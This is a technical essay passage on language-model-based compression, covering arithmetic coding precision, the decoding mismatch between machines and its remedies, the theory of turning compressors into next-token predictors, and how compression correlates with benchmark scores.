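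Online compressors do badly on short files because they have little data to learn from. On a 152 KB excerpt from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, cmix uses 1.63 bits per byte, almost twice its rate on enwik9, and nncp uses 3.96, worse than gzip's 2.85. These comparisons come from *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026), which describes a compressor built on a pretrained model with 135 million parameters. That compressor uses 0.918 bits per byte on the excerpt, not counting about 500 MB of parameters.

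### Rounded probabilities

An arithmetic coder usually works with whole numbers. It divides a total of $T$ counts among the tokens and gives each at least one, so that every token can be encoded. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, these minimum counts leave only $T - V$ to express the model's probabilities. Any token that is not extremely rare then takes about

$$\log_2 \frac{T}{T-V}$$

bits more than its loss.

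Nacrith's model has a vocabulary of 49,152. With 16-bit counts, the total $T$ is 65,536, so the minimum counts use up 75% of it and the excess is 2 bits per token. A token predicted at 0.99 takes 2.01 bits instead of 0.01. With 24-bit counts, the excess falls to about 0.004 bits. On the first megabyte of enwik8 (the first tenth of enwik9), switching from 16-bit to 24-bit counts cut the compressed size from 1.82 to 1.30 bits per byte. Saving 2 bits per token would account for about that much if tokens average four bytes.

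Delétang and colleagues had probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens at each position, which they rescaled to add up to one. This almost fully recovers the distribution, but gives every other token zero probability. A working compressor would also need a way to encode the occasional token outside the top 100.

Nacrith then went below its language model's own loss, from 1.30 to 0.90 bits per byte, with help from a second predictor that counts short token sequences in the file as it goes. When this predictor is confident (entropy below 1.5 bits), the program uses its forecast and skips the language model. The compressed file's length still follows the summed loss, but the loss is now that of the combined predictor.

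A weighted average of the two predictors gained almost nothing, because the weight on the language model quickly approached 100%. Choosing between them token by token worked much better. The gain is surprisingly large given that the other predictor looks back at most four tokens, possibly because its counts cover the whole file so far, while the language model uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

Both enwik8 and *Alice* are probably in the language model's training data. Tacconelli therefore also compressed a British government report published a year after the model's release, and got 0.72 bits per byte. This shows the method works on new text, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation helped on the older files, since official prose may be easier to predict than Lewis Carroll's.

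### Short contexts and unfamiliar text

Delétang and colleagues cut every file into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. The start of a piece takes more bits to encode because the model has no context for it. Cutting enwik9 this way raised gzip's rate from 32.3% to 48.1% and LZMA2's from 23.0% to 50.0%. The language models were tested only on such pieces, so a longer context might have lowered their rates.

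Sliding the context window along the text takes more computation. When Nacrith's window fills up, the program drops the oldest 512 tokens. Recomputing the model's internal state for the remaining 1,536 took 693 milliseconds on a cheap graphics card, while shifting the stored state took 19 milliseconds. For large files, Nacrith also splits the text among up to eight parallel copies of the model, each of which starts without context.

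Fine-tuning on similar text lowers the loss, but the decoder then needs the changed weights too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a model, for different kinds of chatbot answers. The adapters roughly halved the compressed size compared with the original model, but that size doesn't include the adapters themselves, which both sender and receiver must have. FineZip, a 2024 compressor based on an eight-billion-parameter model, instead stores its adapter in the compressed file. A 50 MB adapter that lowered the compressed size from 10% to 5% of the original would save space only on more than a gigabyte of text.

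Haddadi and Teahan (2026) reported much less favourable results in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*. Traditional programs compressed text in eight widely spoken languages considerably better than Llama-3.2-1B did, especially outside English. Poor predictions don't easily explain the English result, because Vieira and colleagues measured a loss of 0.76 bits per byte for the same model on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to compressing the text to 9.5% of its original size. Part of the difference probably comes from how the compressor handled probabilities, pieces of text or model size.

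Haddadi and Teahan also found that the model compressed some datasets worse than others even though it modelled them more accurately. If accuracy is measured per token, this can happen because some languages split into more tokens per byte than others.

### Speed

The decoder recovers the tokens one at a time, so it has to run the model once for each. On the same cheap graphics card, Nacrith processes 20 to 30 tokens per second once its window is full. At four bytes per token, a single copy of the model would take about four months to process enwik9.

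A smaller model and better hardware make compression much faster. Bellard reports in *ts_zip* a speed of up to 1 MB per second on an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, using a 169-million-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. That is still about ten times slower than gzip. The program compresses enwik9 to 135 MB. Adding 169 MB for the parameters gives an adjusted rate of about 30%, slightly better than gzip's 32.3%.

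### When two machines disagree

The decoder must use exactly the same probabilities as the encoder, but a change of hardware or software can make graphics processors add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. The differences are tiny, but they pass through the many layers of a neural network, and the arithmetic decoder then amplifies them.

In the four-token text from earlier, the encoder gave the first token a probability of 0.5 and sent a code that stands for 0.3359375. Suppose the decoder's machine computes 0.502 for that token and gets everything else right. The table shows the number each decoder would use to look up each token.

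| Position | Interval of the correct token | Number with 0.5 | Number with 0.502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 (or 0.502) | 0.3359 | 0.3359 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6719 | 0.6692 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6875 | 0.6768 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6094 | 0.5960 |

At position 4 the number falls just below 0.6, so the decoder outputs the wrong token. Each step divides the error by the probability of the token, so the error doubles with every bit of loss. An error of a thousandth of the line grows to the length of the whole line after about ten bits. Once one token is wrong, the rest of the output is unrelated to the original.

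In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop, then tried to decompress them on another with a different processor. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly. An article about the Russian romance film *Crush* was decoded as an advertisement for rock crushers and cement mills. The decoder typically recovered the first token or two, as we would expect if the error starts small and doubles with each bit.

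### Agreeing on rounded probabilities

Adler and Tang's solution, PMATIC, makes both machines round their probabilities to the same values. It works as long as the machines' original probabilities differ by no more than an agreed tolerance $\delta$.

PMATIC first gives each token a fixed string of bits (17 bits for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens) and codes the token one bit at a time. For each bit, both machines add up the probabilities of the tokens that match the bits coded so far and work out the chance that the next bit is 1. They then divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins of width $2r$.

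If the encoder's probability is at least $\delta$ away from the edges between bins, the decoder's must lie in the same bin, and both use the bin's centre. If the encoder's probability is closer than that to an edge, the decoder's could lie on the other side, so both use that edge. The encoder first sends a helper bit to indicate which rule applies, 0 for the centre and 1 for the edge. When the bit is 1, the decoder picks the edge nearest its own probability, which is always the correct one if $r$ is more than $2\delta$.

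The paper's example has eight tokens, a tolerance of 0.01 and four bins of width 0.25. The encoder has to send a token with the bits 100, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.2.

| Bit | Chance that the bit is 1 | Helper bit | Rounded chance | Bits spent on the token | Bits spent on the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.482 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
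| 0 | 0.507 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.64 |

The total is 6.5 bits, while the token's loss is 2.32 bits. Most of the excess comes from the one helper bit that is 1, because the code assigns that value a fixed probability of $\delta/r$, or 0.08. Wider bins would make such helper bits rarer but would round the probabilities more coarsely. With the best bin width, the extra length per bit grows roughly as $\sqrt{\delta\log(1/\delta)}$, so making the tolerance $\delta$ a hundred times smaller reduces the extra length only about tenfold.

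The method is most wasteful on easy tokens. At a tolerance of 0.01, it rounds the probability of even a certain bit to 0.875, so encoding that bit takes 0.19 bits, plus 0.12 for the helper. Over a token's 17 bits, this adds up to 5.3 bits, even when the token's loss is almost zero. The compressed sizes that Adler and Tang measured for about 10 MB of enwik8 fit this estimate well.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Compressed size with Llama 3.1 8B (% of original) |
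|---|---|
| None (ordinary arithmetic coding) | 7.8 |
| 0.00001 | 8.5 |
| 0.001 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 24.9 |

Between the two laptops, a tolerance of 0.001 failed on every file, and 0.01 recovered all of them. Reliable decoding therefore made the compressed file more than three times as long. LZMA2 compresses the whole of enwik9 to slightly under 24.9% of its original size. Adler and Tang report much worse rates for ordinary compressors, 46% for gzip and 36% for cmix, but those programs do poorly on short files.

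Helper bits took up about a third of the compressed files, and a better estimate of how often they are 1 would shorten the code. Only 1.1% of them were 1 at this tolerance, against the 8% that the code allows for. Correct decoding was not guaranteed, because some of the differences between the laptops were larger than the tolerance covers.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, allow for much larger disagreements between the encoder's and decoder's probabilities. Their encoder sorts tokens into groups of similar probability, then sends the group and just enough bits to distinguish the token from others that the decoder might place in the same group. Every token takes at least two bits, however predictable it is. When they set the method to tolerate probabilities that differ by a factor of three to five, the files took up 20 to 22% of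 their original size, compared with 57% for gzip. Just over 90% of the Wikipedia articles were recovered correctly, so the compression was not reliably lossless.

Another remedy is to make the model's arithmetic identical on every machine. Bellard's ts_zip does this, so its files decode on a different graphics card or processor with no helper bits. Adler and Tang note that such exact reproducibility makes models run slower. High precision alone does not ensure identical results. Nacrith adjusts its language model's probabilities after each token in 64-bit arithmetic, but Tacconelli promises identical results for that step only on the same type of graphics processor with the same software versions.

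Even compressors that run only on the main processor can depend on its model. In *cmix-obias*, the only such dependence is a pair of instructions that look up approximate reciprocals in a built-in table. The entry includes a three-second test that checks whether a machine has the same table as the machine that made the file.

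## Can any compressor be turned into a language model?

The compressors whose output sizes come closest to the summed loss start with a predictor and use arithmetic coding to turn its probabilities into bits. gzip has no predictor. It replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. But by the Kraft inequality, the lengths of any prefix-free code imply a probability for every text, so a compressor's file sizes should also imply predictions about what comes next.

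### Predictions from file sizes

Let $C(x)$ be the size in bits of the compressed version of $x$. To predict the symbol after $x$, append each candidate $b$ in turn, compress the result and see how much the file has grown. Each candidate's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus the growth:

$$q(b \mid x) = \frac{2^{-(C(xb) - C(x))}}{S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_{b'} 2^{-(C(xb') - C(x))}$$

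Delétang and colleagues credit the idea of predicting with a compressor to a 2000 paper by Eibe Frank, Chang Chui and Ian Witten on sorting texts into categories. If $C(x)$ were exactly a language model's summed loss on $x$, appending $b$ would increase it by the model's loss on $b$, and the formula would return the model's probabilities.

gzip is far from this ideal because it writes whole bytes. On enwik9 it averages 2.6 bits per character, so the file grows by one byte about every three characters, and most characters don't change its size at all.

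Suppose an alphabet has 27 symbols, and gzip's code at some point uses five bits or fewer for the ten most common symbols and six to eight bits for the rest. If the last byte of the file is already full, every candidate adds one byte. All 27 weights are then $2^{-8}$, so each symbol gets a probability of 1/27 and the loss is 4.75 bits whatever comes next. If the last byte has five unused bits, the ten most common symbols fit without lengthening the file, and each gets a probability of 0.099 (a loss of 3.33 bits). The other 17 each add a byte and get a probability of 0.0004 (11.33 bits). In both cases the loss is higher than gzip's own average of 2.6 bits.

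The extra loss comes from dividing by $S(x)$. Summed over a text, the growths cancel except for the first and last file sizes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = C(x_1, \ldots, x_n) - C(\text{empty text}) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 S(x_{<t})$$

The predictor matches the compressor only if the last sum is close to zero or negative. When ten symbols fit into the last byte, their weights add up to ten, and scaling them down to probabilities adds about 3.3 bits to the loss.

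Testing one symbol at a time causes another problem, which Delétang and colleagues point out. gzip can encode a repeated phrase such as "House of Lords" with a single reference, but the saving appears only when the whole phrase is present, so the formula can miss it by testing single bytes.

### gzip as a writer

Delétang and colleagues compared gzip with the Chinchilla language models as generators. Each system repeatedly sampled the next item from its own predictions and added it to the context. For text, the context was 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, cut off mid-sentence, and each system wrote 100 more bytes. gzip produced strings of letters, digits and punctuation, with an occasional short word such as "are". All three sizes of Chinchilla wrote grammatical English. One continuation from the largest model began "she may elect to sit in the House as a life peer",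 but no model reproduced the article's actual sentence.

For photographs, the systems were given the left half of each row of pixels and generated the right half, one row at a time. Chinchilla's completions were much less noisy than gzip's but got worse further from the given half, because each error became part of the context for later pixels. On recorded speech, Chinchilla produced repeating loops, and Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, judge gzip the better generator. The comparison relies on inspecting samples, so it doesn't measure how much worse gzip's predictions are.

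File sizes are more useful for comparing long pieces of text, because rounding to a whole byte matters little when a file grows by hundreds of bytes. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) surveys classifiers that append an unknown text to a sample from each category and choose the category whose compressed file grows least. But gzip normally looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it can't use anything earlier in the sample. Language models compress text far better than gzip but give unpredictable results when used to measure similarity this way, probably because two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in their training data.

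### Looking inside the compressor

Some compressors compute probabilities internally, so there is no need to infer them from file sizes. The PAQ family, for example, predicts each bit with a weighted mixture of many small models. *From Imitation to Prediction, Data Compression vs Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes generating text with a PAQ compressor that is trained on a text and then frozen, so that it doesn't learn from its own random output. According to *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025), methods that use a compressor's internal structure apply to fewer compressors than the file-size method but scale better.

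A compressor without explicit probabilities can still have a structure from which to derive them. LZ78, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1978, cuts a sequence into phrases, each made of an earlier phrase plus one new symbol. It cuts 01100110011 into 0, 1, 10, 01, 100 and 11. Sagan and Weissman predict the next symbol by counting how earlier phrases that began like the current one continued. They smooth these counts, and one version of their method amounts to Laplace's rule.

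Four of those six phrases begin with 1 and two with 0, so the next phrase has probability 5/8 of beginning with 1. After a 1, two phrases continue with 0 and one with 1, so a 0 has probability 3/5. After 10, the only longer phrase continues with 0, so a 1 has probability 1/3. The new phrase 101 has probability 5/8 × 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. Each of the other seven possible new phrases also has probability 1/8. LZ78 itself would send the number of the earlier phrase (one of seven, counting the empty phrase) and one new bit, which takes about 3.8 bits.

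Sagan and Weissman prove that this difference, divided by the length of the sequence, shrinks to zero for every sequence. The predictor therefore does poorly on any sequence that the compressor fails to compress. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the example of the binary numbers written one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A short program can print this sequence, but LZ78 fails to compress it in the long run, so the predictor's loss must approach one bit per symbol, the same as for coin flips.

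### Whole texts and next tokens

For complete texts, the conversion from code to probabilities loses nothing. Let $c(x)$ be the length of the codeword for a complete text $x$, and let

$$Q(x) = \frac{2^{-c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{-c(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all complete texts. Goldberg and colleagues show that the divergence from the source $p$ to $Q$ is the expected code length minus the entropy, plus $\log_2 Z$. For a prefix-free code, $Z$ is at most one, so the last term is never positive. A compressor that averages 5 bits above the entropy per text therefore defines a distribution with an excess loss of at most 5 bits per text.

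Next-token probabilities are hard to compute from $Q$ because the probability that a text starts with a given opening is the sum of $Q$ over every complete text with that opening, and there are far too many such texts to list. The file-size method avoids this sum by compressing the unfinished text as if it were complete.

That shortcut has a weaker guarantee. Goldberg and colleagues show that if the compressor averages within $\varepsilon$ bits of the entropy on the context plus the next token, the prediction of that token has an average excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ bits. But this bound applies separately to each token. For a compressor within two bits of the entropy at every length, the bound is two bits per token, which is useless when a good language model's total loss is three or four.

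Mazor and colleagues show how such errors add up, using a source that independently produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. If compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits, the ratio of the two symbols' weights is always a power of two. The closest the formula can get to 0.6 and 0.4 is therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which has an excess loss of 0.014 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols the excess is at least 14,000 bits, even though arithmetic coding can compress the whole sequence to within two bits of the entropy on average.

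### Compressors that keep texts in order

Mazor and colleagues found that the sum over all texts becomes manageable if the compressor is monotone, meaning that text $x$ comes before text $y$ in dictionary order exactly when the codeword for $x$ comes before that for $y$. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the intervals for the texts in dictionary order. gzip doesn't, because its output can begin with a table based on the letters in a whole block of text.

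Their theorem covers texts up to a fixed maximum length and programs that run in time polynomial in that length. By the familiar two-bit bound for arithmetic coding, a next-token predictor with an excess loss of $\delta$ bits per text gives a monotone compressor whose expected code length is at most $\delta + 2$ bits above the entropy. Conversely, a prefix-free monotone compressor whose expected code length is $\delta$ bits above the entropy gives a next-token predictor with an excess loss of at most $\delta$ bits per text.

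We can build the predictor by decoding random bits. We flip a fair coin until the results form a codeword, then output the text it encodes. A codeword of length $l$ comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so the text it encodes has at least that probability, and the text's loss is at most its code length. The table shows a monotone code for the four two-letter texts over the alphabet {a, b}.

| Text | Codeword | Three-bit strings that decode to it |
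|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| ab | 10 | 100, 101 |
| ba | 110 | 110 |
| bb | 111 | 111 |

Six of the eight strings decode to a text that begins with "a", so "a" has probability 6/8 as the first letter. Four of those six decode to "aa", so the next letter after an "a" is "a" with probability 4/6. If some strings contained no codeword, the procedure would assign each to the last text whose codeword comes before it, which only adds to that text's probability.

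In a monotone code, all the strings that decode to texts with a given opening are next to one another, so we can find the size of the block from its two ends. Counting the strings one by one would be infeasible for a code with thousands of bits. In the table, we can find the end of the block for "a" by binary search. The string 100 decodes to "ab", so the boundary is further on. Next, 110 decodes to "ba", which is past the boundary, and 101 decodes to "ab", so the boundary lies between 101 and 110. Each test halves the range, so the search takes about 1,000 steps for $2^{1000}$ strings. Dividing the size of the block by the total number of strings gives the probability of the opening. Dividing the probability of the opening plus a token by that of the opening alone gives the probability of that token coming next.

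If we swapped the codewords of "ab" and "ba", the strings for texts that begin with "a" would be 000 to 011 and, separately, 110. In a long unordered code, such strings can be scattered over too many places for a search to find them all.

The method is too slow to use. For texts of 2,048 bytes, decoding one random string means searching $2^{16{,}384}$ possible texts, which takes about 16,000 runs of the compressor. Finding one boundary takes about 16,000 decodings, or more than 250 million runs. Also, most order-preserving compressors used for text are arithmetic coders, which already contain a predictor.

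### The two-bit gap

The two bits are the rounding overhead of arithmetic coding. Mazor and colleagues note that no method, monotone or not, can guarantee an excess below one bit for every source, since a codeword takes at least one bit even when one text is almost certain. If we turned a predictor into a compressor and back, the new predictor's total loss over a million tokens would be at most two bits higher than the original's.

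### Why order cannot be dropped

Mazor and colleagues use cryptography to show that the condition is necessary. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most cryptographers believe they do. If they exist, then pseudorandom generators also exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string.

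A source could pick a random 1,000-bit seed, stretch it to 2,000 pseudorandom bits, and write those bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decoder can recompute the rest. The compressed text is 1,000 bits long, exactly the entropy of the source, and both encoding and decoding are fast.

A next-token predictor reads from left to right, so it has to predict the pseudorandom part first. If it predicted those 2,000 bits much better than chance, it would distinguish them from coin flips, which no efficient program can do. Its loss is therefore about 2,000 bits or more, at least twice the entropy. The theorem makes this precise for long seeds, where the excess loss is at least nearly the length of the seed.

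The compressor is not monotone, because it orders texts by their last 1,000 bits while a dictionary orders them by their first bits. If the source wrote the seed first, a predictor could reach the entropy, losing one bit on each bit of the seed and nothing on the rest, which it could compute. Goldberg and colleagues use the same kind of source, with the seed last, to separate generating text from predicting it. A program can easily write such texts by choosing the seed first, but no efficient program can predict them.

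The converse relies on a slightly weaker notion, an infinitely-often one-way function, which only has to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. If no such functions exist, any good efficient compressor, monotone or not, yields a good predictor. Decoding random bits still generates texts efficiently, and Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that, without such functions, any efficient generator of this kind can be turned into an approximate next-bit predictor.

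After this conversion, the predictor and a model with the compressor's excess loss may give different probabilities to an event, but the difference is at most a chosen small $\varepsilon$. The predictor's loss can still be infinite if it gives some rare text a probability of zero. Mixing in a uniform guess with weight one half fixes this, and Goldberg and colleagues show that for texts of $n$ bits, the expected loss then exceeds the entropy by at most $\varepsilon n$ bits plus a constant.

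### What "language modeling is compression" means

Every language model can be turned into a compressor. The converse holds to within two bits per text for compressors that preserve order, but it fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that the missing order explains why language models built from ordinary compressors have performed poorly. For gzip this is probably a minor cause, because its whole-byte output and the one-byte lookahead already make the predictions bad. Even a perfect conversion could guarantee only a loss of about 2.6 bits per character on Wikipedia text, four times that of Chinchilla 70B. The proof also uses artificial sources, and nobody has shown that information in human writing is hidden in this way.

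The entropy of a source is the lowest loss that a predictor with unlimited computing power can reach, but no efficient predictor comes near it on the pseudorandom source. Next-bit pseudoentropy, a measure from cryptography, is roughly the lowest loss that any efficient predictor can reach. Mazor and colleagues prove that it is within two bits of the shortest average length to which an efficient monotone compressor can reduce the source. Some of a model's excess loss could therefore be impossible for any efficient model to remove, however much data it trained on.

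Another 2026 theorem, by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima, reaches a related conclusion without assuming anything about one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as a test that applies to one source at a time. The test divides the text into short blocks and measures, for each block, the length of the shortest fast program that prints it when given the earlier blocks. An efficient program can predict the next symbol accurately at most positions if and only if these lengths add up to about the entropy of the source, apart from a small allowance per block. The pseudorandom source fails the test because its early blocks have no short description based only on what came before them.

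This equivalence holds only for a fixed level of accuracy, and halving the error roughly squares the running time. Goldberg and colleagues add that results of this kind do not yet give guarantees for actual large language models.

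## Does a shorter code mean a more capable model?

Marcus Hutter offers prize money for shrinking a Wikipedia file because he believes that learning to compress text well leads to intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado linked compression to intelligence in 1998, and Matt Mahoney, who ranks compressors on the same file, did so in 1999. According to Huang and colleagues, some researchers consider compression and intelligence fundamentally equivalent.

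The argument is that every regularity a model has learned saves bits. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408". A model that has learned only that a three-digit number comes next needs about 10 bits for the answer, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. Similarly, knowing grammar saves bits on word endings, and knowing geography saves bits on the names of capitals. On text it has never seen, a model can save bits only if it has learned patterns that such text follows.

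Total code length doesn't show what a model has learned, because better predictions of cookie notices shorten the code too. Whether a shorter code goes along with the abilities people care about is therefore an empirical question.

### Thirty-one models on a line

Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. For each of three abilities, they gathered text recent enough that the models had probably not trained on it, and measured each model's bits per character with a context of 1,900 tokens. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A correlation of −1 would mean that the scores fall in a straight line as the code gets longer.

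| Ability | Fresh text (2023) | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | Mostly Python code, 98 million | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Research papers, 101 million | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 |

Over all three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average test score was −0.93. On web pages, for example, Llama 2 7B used 0.612 bits per character and averaged 51.1% on the knowledge tests, while Llama 2 70B used 0.527 and averaged 63.1%. Three million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

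Part of this correlation comes from size, since larger models both compress better and score higher. In a rough check using the published figures, the correlation on the knowledge tests is −0.81 among the seven models with six or seven billion parameters, and Mistral 7B accounts for much of it. It is only −0.31 among the six models with 50 to 72 billion, whose scores are all within about two points of one another. Code length therefore separates weak models from strong ones much better than it ranks models with similar scores. Falcon 40B scored three points higher than Llama 2 13B despite using more bits (0.593 against 0.581), and the difference in bits is about six times the variation between random samples of the text.

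How well the line fits also depends on the choice of text. Huang and colleagues found a much worse fit when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of program code. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks.

The strength of the correlation also depends partly on how researchers format the questions. Huang and colleagues hid MMLU's answer options from the models and took the answer with the highest probability. When they used the usual format, with the options listed, the correlation was markedly weaker, and the Yi and Qwen models gained nearly 20 points on average. They suspect that some developers had trained their models for multiple-choice exams, which is plausible.

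Measuring code length on fresh text guards against memorised passages, but models may also have trained on the benchmark questions, which would make their scores too high. Huang and colleagues looked for this by averaging the loss on the least probable fifth of each question's tokens. The Qwen models had abnormally low averages on two mathematics benchmarks, so the researchers left them out of the mathematics fit. Qwen 7B and Yi 6B both used 0.483 bits per character on the mathematics papers, but Qwen averaged 35.3% on the benchmarks and Yi 28.0%.

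Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking LLMs by compression*, reached the same conclusion from much less evidence. They compressed two million words of Wikipedia text with five models and found that better compressors scored higher on three tasks. But they compared only three models on one task and two on each of the others, mostly using scores from other papers. If compression and scores were unrelated, the two rankings would still match on all three tasks one time in 24.

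### Newer models

The linear relation between compression and coding ability has not held up well for newer models that write code. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with recent models and found no clear relation. They then built a broader test covering writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. They also trained each model briefly on 4,995 examples so that the grading program could read its answers. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark fell from 136 to one after this training.

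With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956. In a relationship like this, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor rather than adding the same number of points, though a short stretch of the curve looks straight. The fit was clearly worse for single tasks and poor for the database query language SQL. On one multilingual benchmark the relationship broke down, partly because some models, especially from the Qwen family, added long runs of repetition and noise after their answers. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that code length cannot yet predict a model's score accurately.

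Across 56 open models, *Information Capacity* finds that MMLU scores are linked much more strongly to compression of English web pages than to compression of Chinese text or program code. But its measure is bits saved per token, relative to the logarithm of the computation, which depends almost entirely on how much text each token holds (the correlation is above 0.98). The result is therefore weak evidence about the loss itself.

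The best recent support comes from models that share one training recipe. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against bits per byte on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve, whatever the text mixture. The smaller models answered almost at random on harder tests, such as school mathematics, so for those tests they measured the bits needed to encode the correct answer after the question. These results also fell on a single curve, though this compares one loss with another.

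Small differences in loss are less informative. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven variants, all with 150 million parameters. Every variant had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the rankings by loss and accuracy differed, and a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, while bits per byte on the same tasks changes more smoothly. These 2026 studies all compare small, closely related models, so they don't settle how well code length would rank the largest models from different developers.

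### Do all bits count equally?

The code length counts every token's bits equally. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, a surname might take 12 bits, while the choice between adding and multiplying takes one bit if the model is undecided. The answer depends on the operation, yet a model would save more bits by getting slightly better at predicting surnames.

Comparing models on the same text largely cancels out the effect of details that no model could predict, such as an arbitrary surname, because they add about the same number of bits to every model's code. The comparison still includes differences in which facts the models have learned, and these can outweigh a difference in reasoning.

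In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin, Gou and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a model with about one billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss fell substantially for only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

Lin and colleagues then changed the training objective to count only some tokens. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. For each token in the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the current model's loss, and counted the loss on only the 60% of tokens with the largest difference (70% for a seven-billion-parameter model). This excludes tokens that both models predict well and tokens that both predict badly, which are often noise. The smaller model averaged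 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. The larger model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

Some of this gain probably comes from the reference model, because its training data included synthetic mathematics problems that resemble the tests more than web pages do. The experiment still shows that the ordinary loss is not the best training target for a particular ability. The loss summed over selected tokens is not a code length for the text, since a decoder needs the other tokens too. A model trained this way could need more bits to encode the raw web pages and still solve more problems.

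*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) selects training tokens without a reference model, keeping those with the highest loss or the highest entropy. Models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained this way matched or improved on the held-out perplexity of ordinary training, with less computation. So a model can skip many of the easy tokens in training and still produce an equally short code for held-out text, easy tokens included.

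Researchers disagree about which tokens matter. Lin and colleagues discard the tokens that are hard for both models, whereas Bal and colleagues may keep them. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that when a model is fine-tuned on little data, uncertain tokens dominate the updates and pull it away from what it learned in pretraining. The method therefore removes the ordinary loss on those tokens. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) weights tokens by fixed word statistics from the corpus, and *LightReasoner* (2025) looks for places where a stronger and a weaker model predict differently.

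### After pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and reason at length. This usually makes the model more useful but worse at predicting plain text. The base version of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, has a loss of 2.61 bits per token on the mixed text in *Information Capacity*. The paper's score for the instruction-trained version implies a loss of about 3.20 bits, or 22% more. *Information Capacity* also finds that newer training methods, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, tend to worsen prediction more.

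Among models that have had this further training, the relation between code length and benchmark scores disappears. *EvoLM* (2025) reports correlations close to zero between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on several reasoning tasks.

Huang and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested only base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They argue that a fine-tuned model no longer models arbitrary text, only answers to queries, and that it gets most of its ability from pretraining. *Information Capacity* likewise cites studies in which pretraining loss predicted the fine-tuned model's performance. The claim therefore covers base models, although most people use fine-tuned ones. It is also harder to check, because some developers, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, have released only the fine-tuned version.

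### Confident mistakes

A less accurate model can have a shorter code, because the loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6, so its average loss is 0.91 bits per question. The second is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, so its average loss is 0.92 bits.

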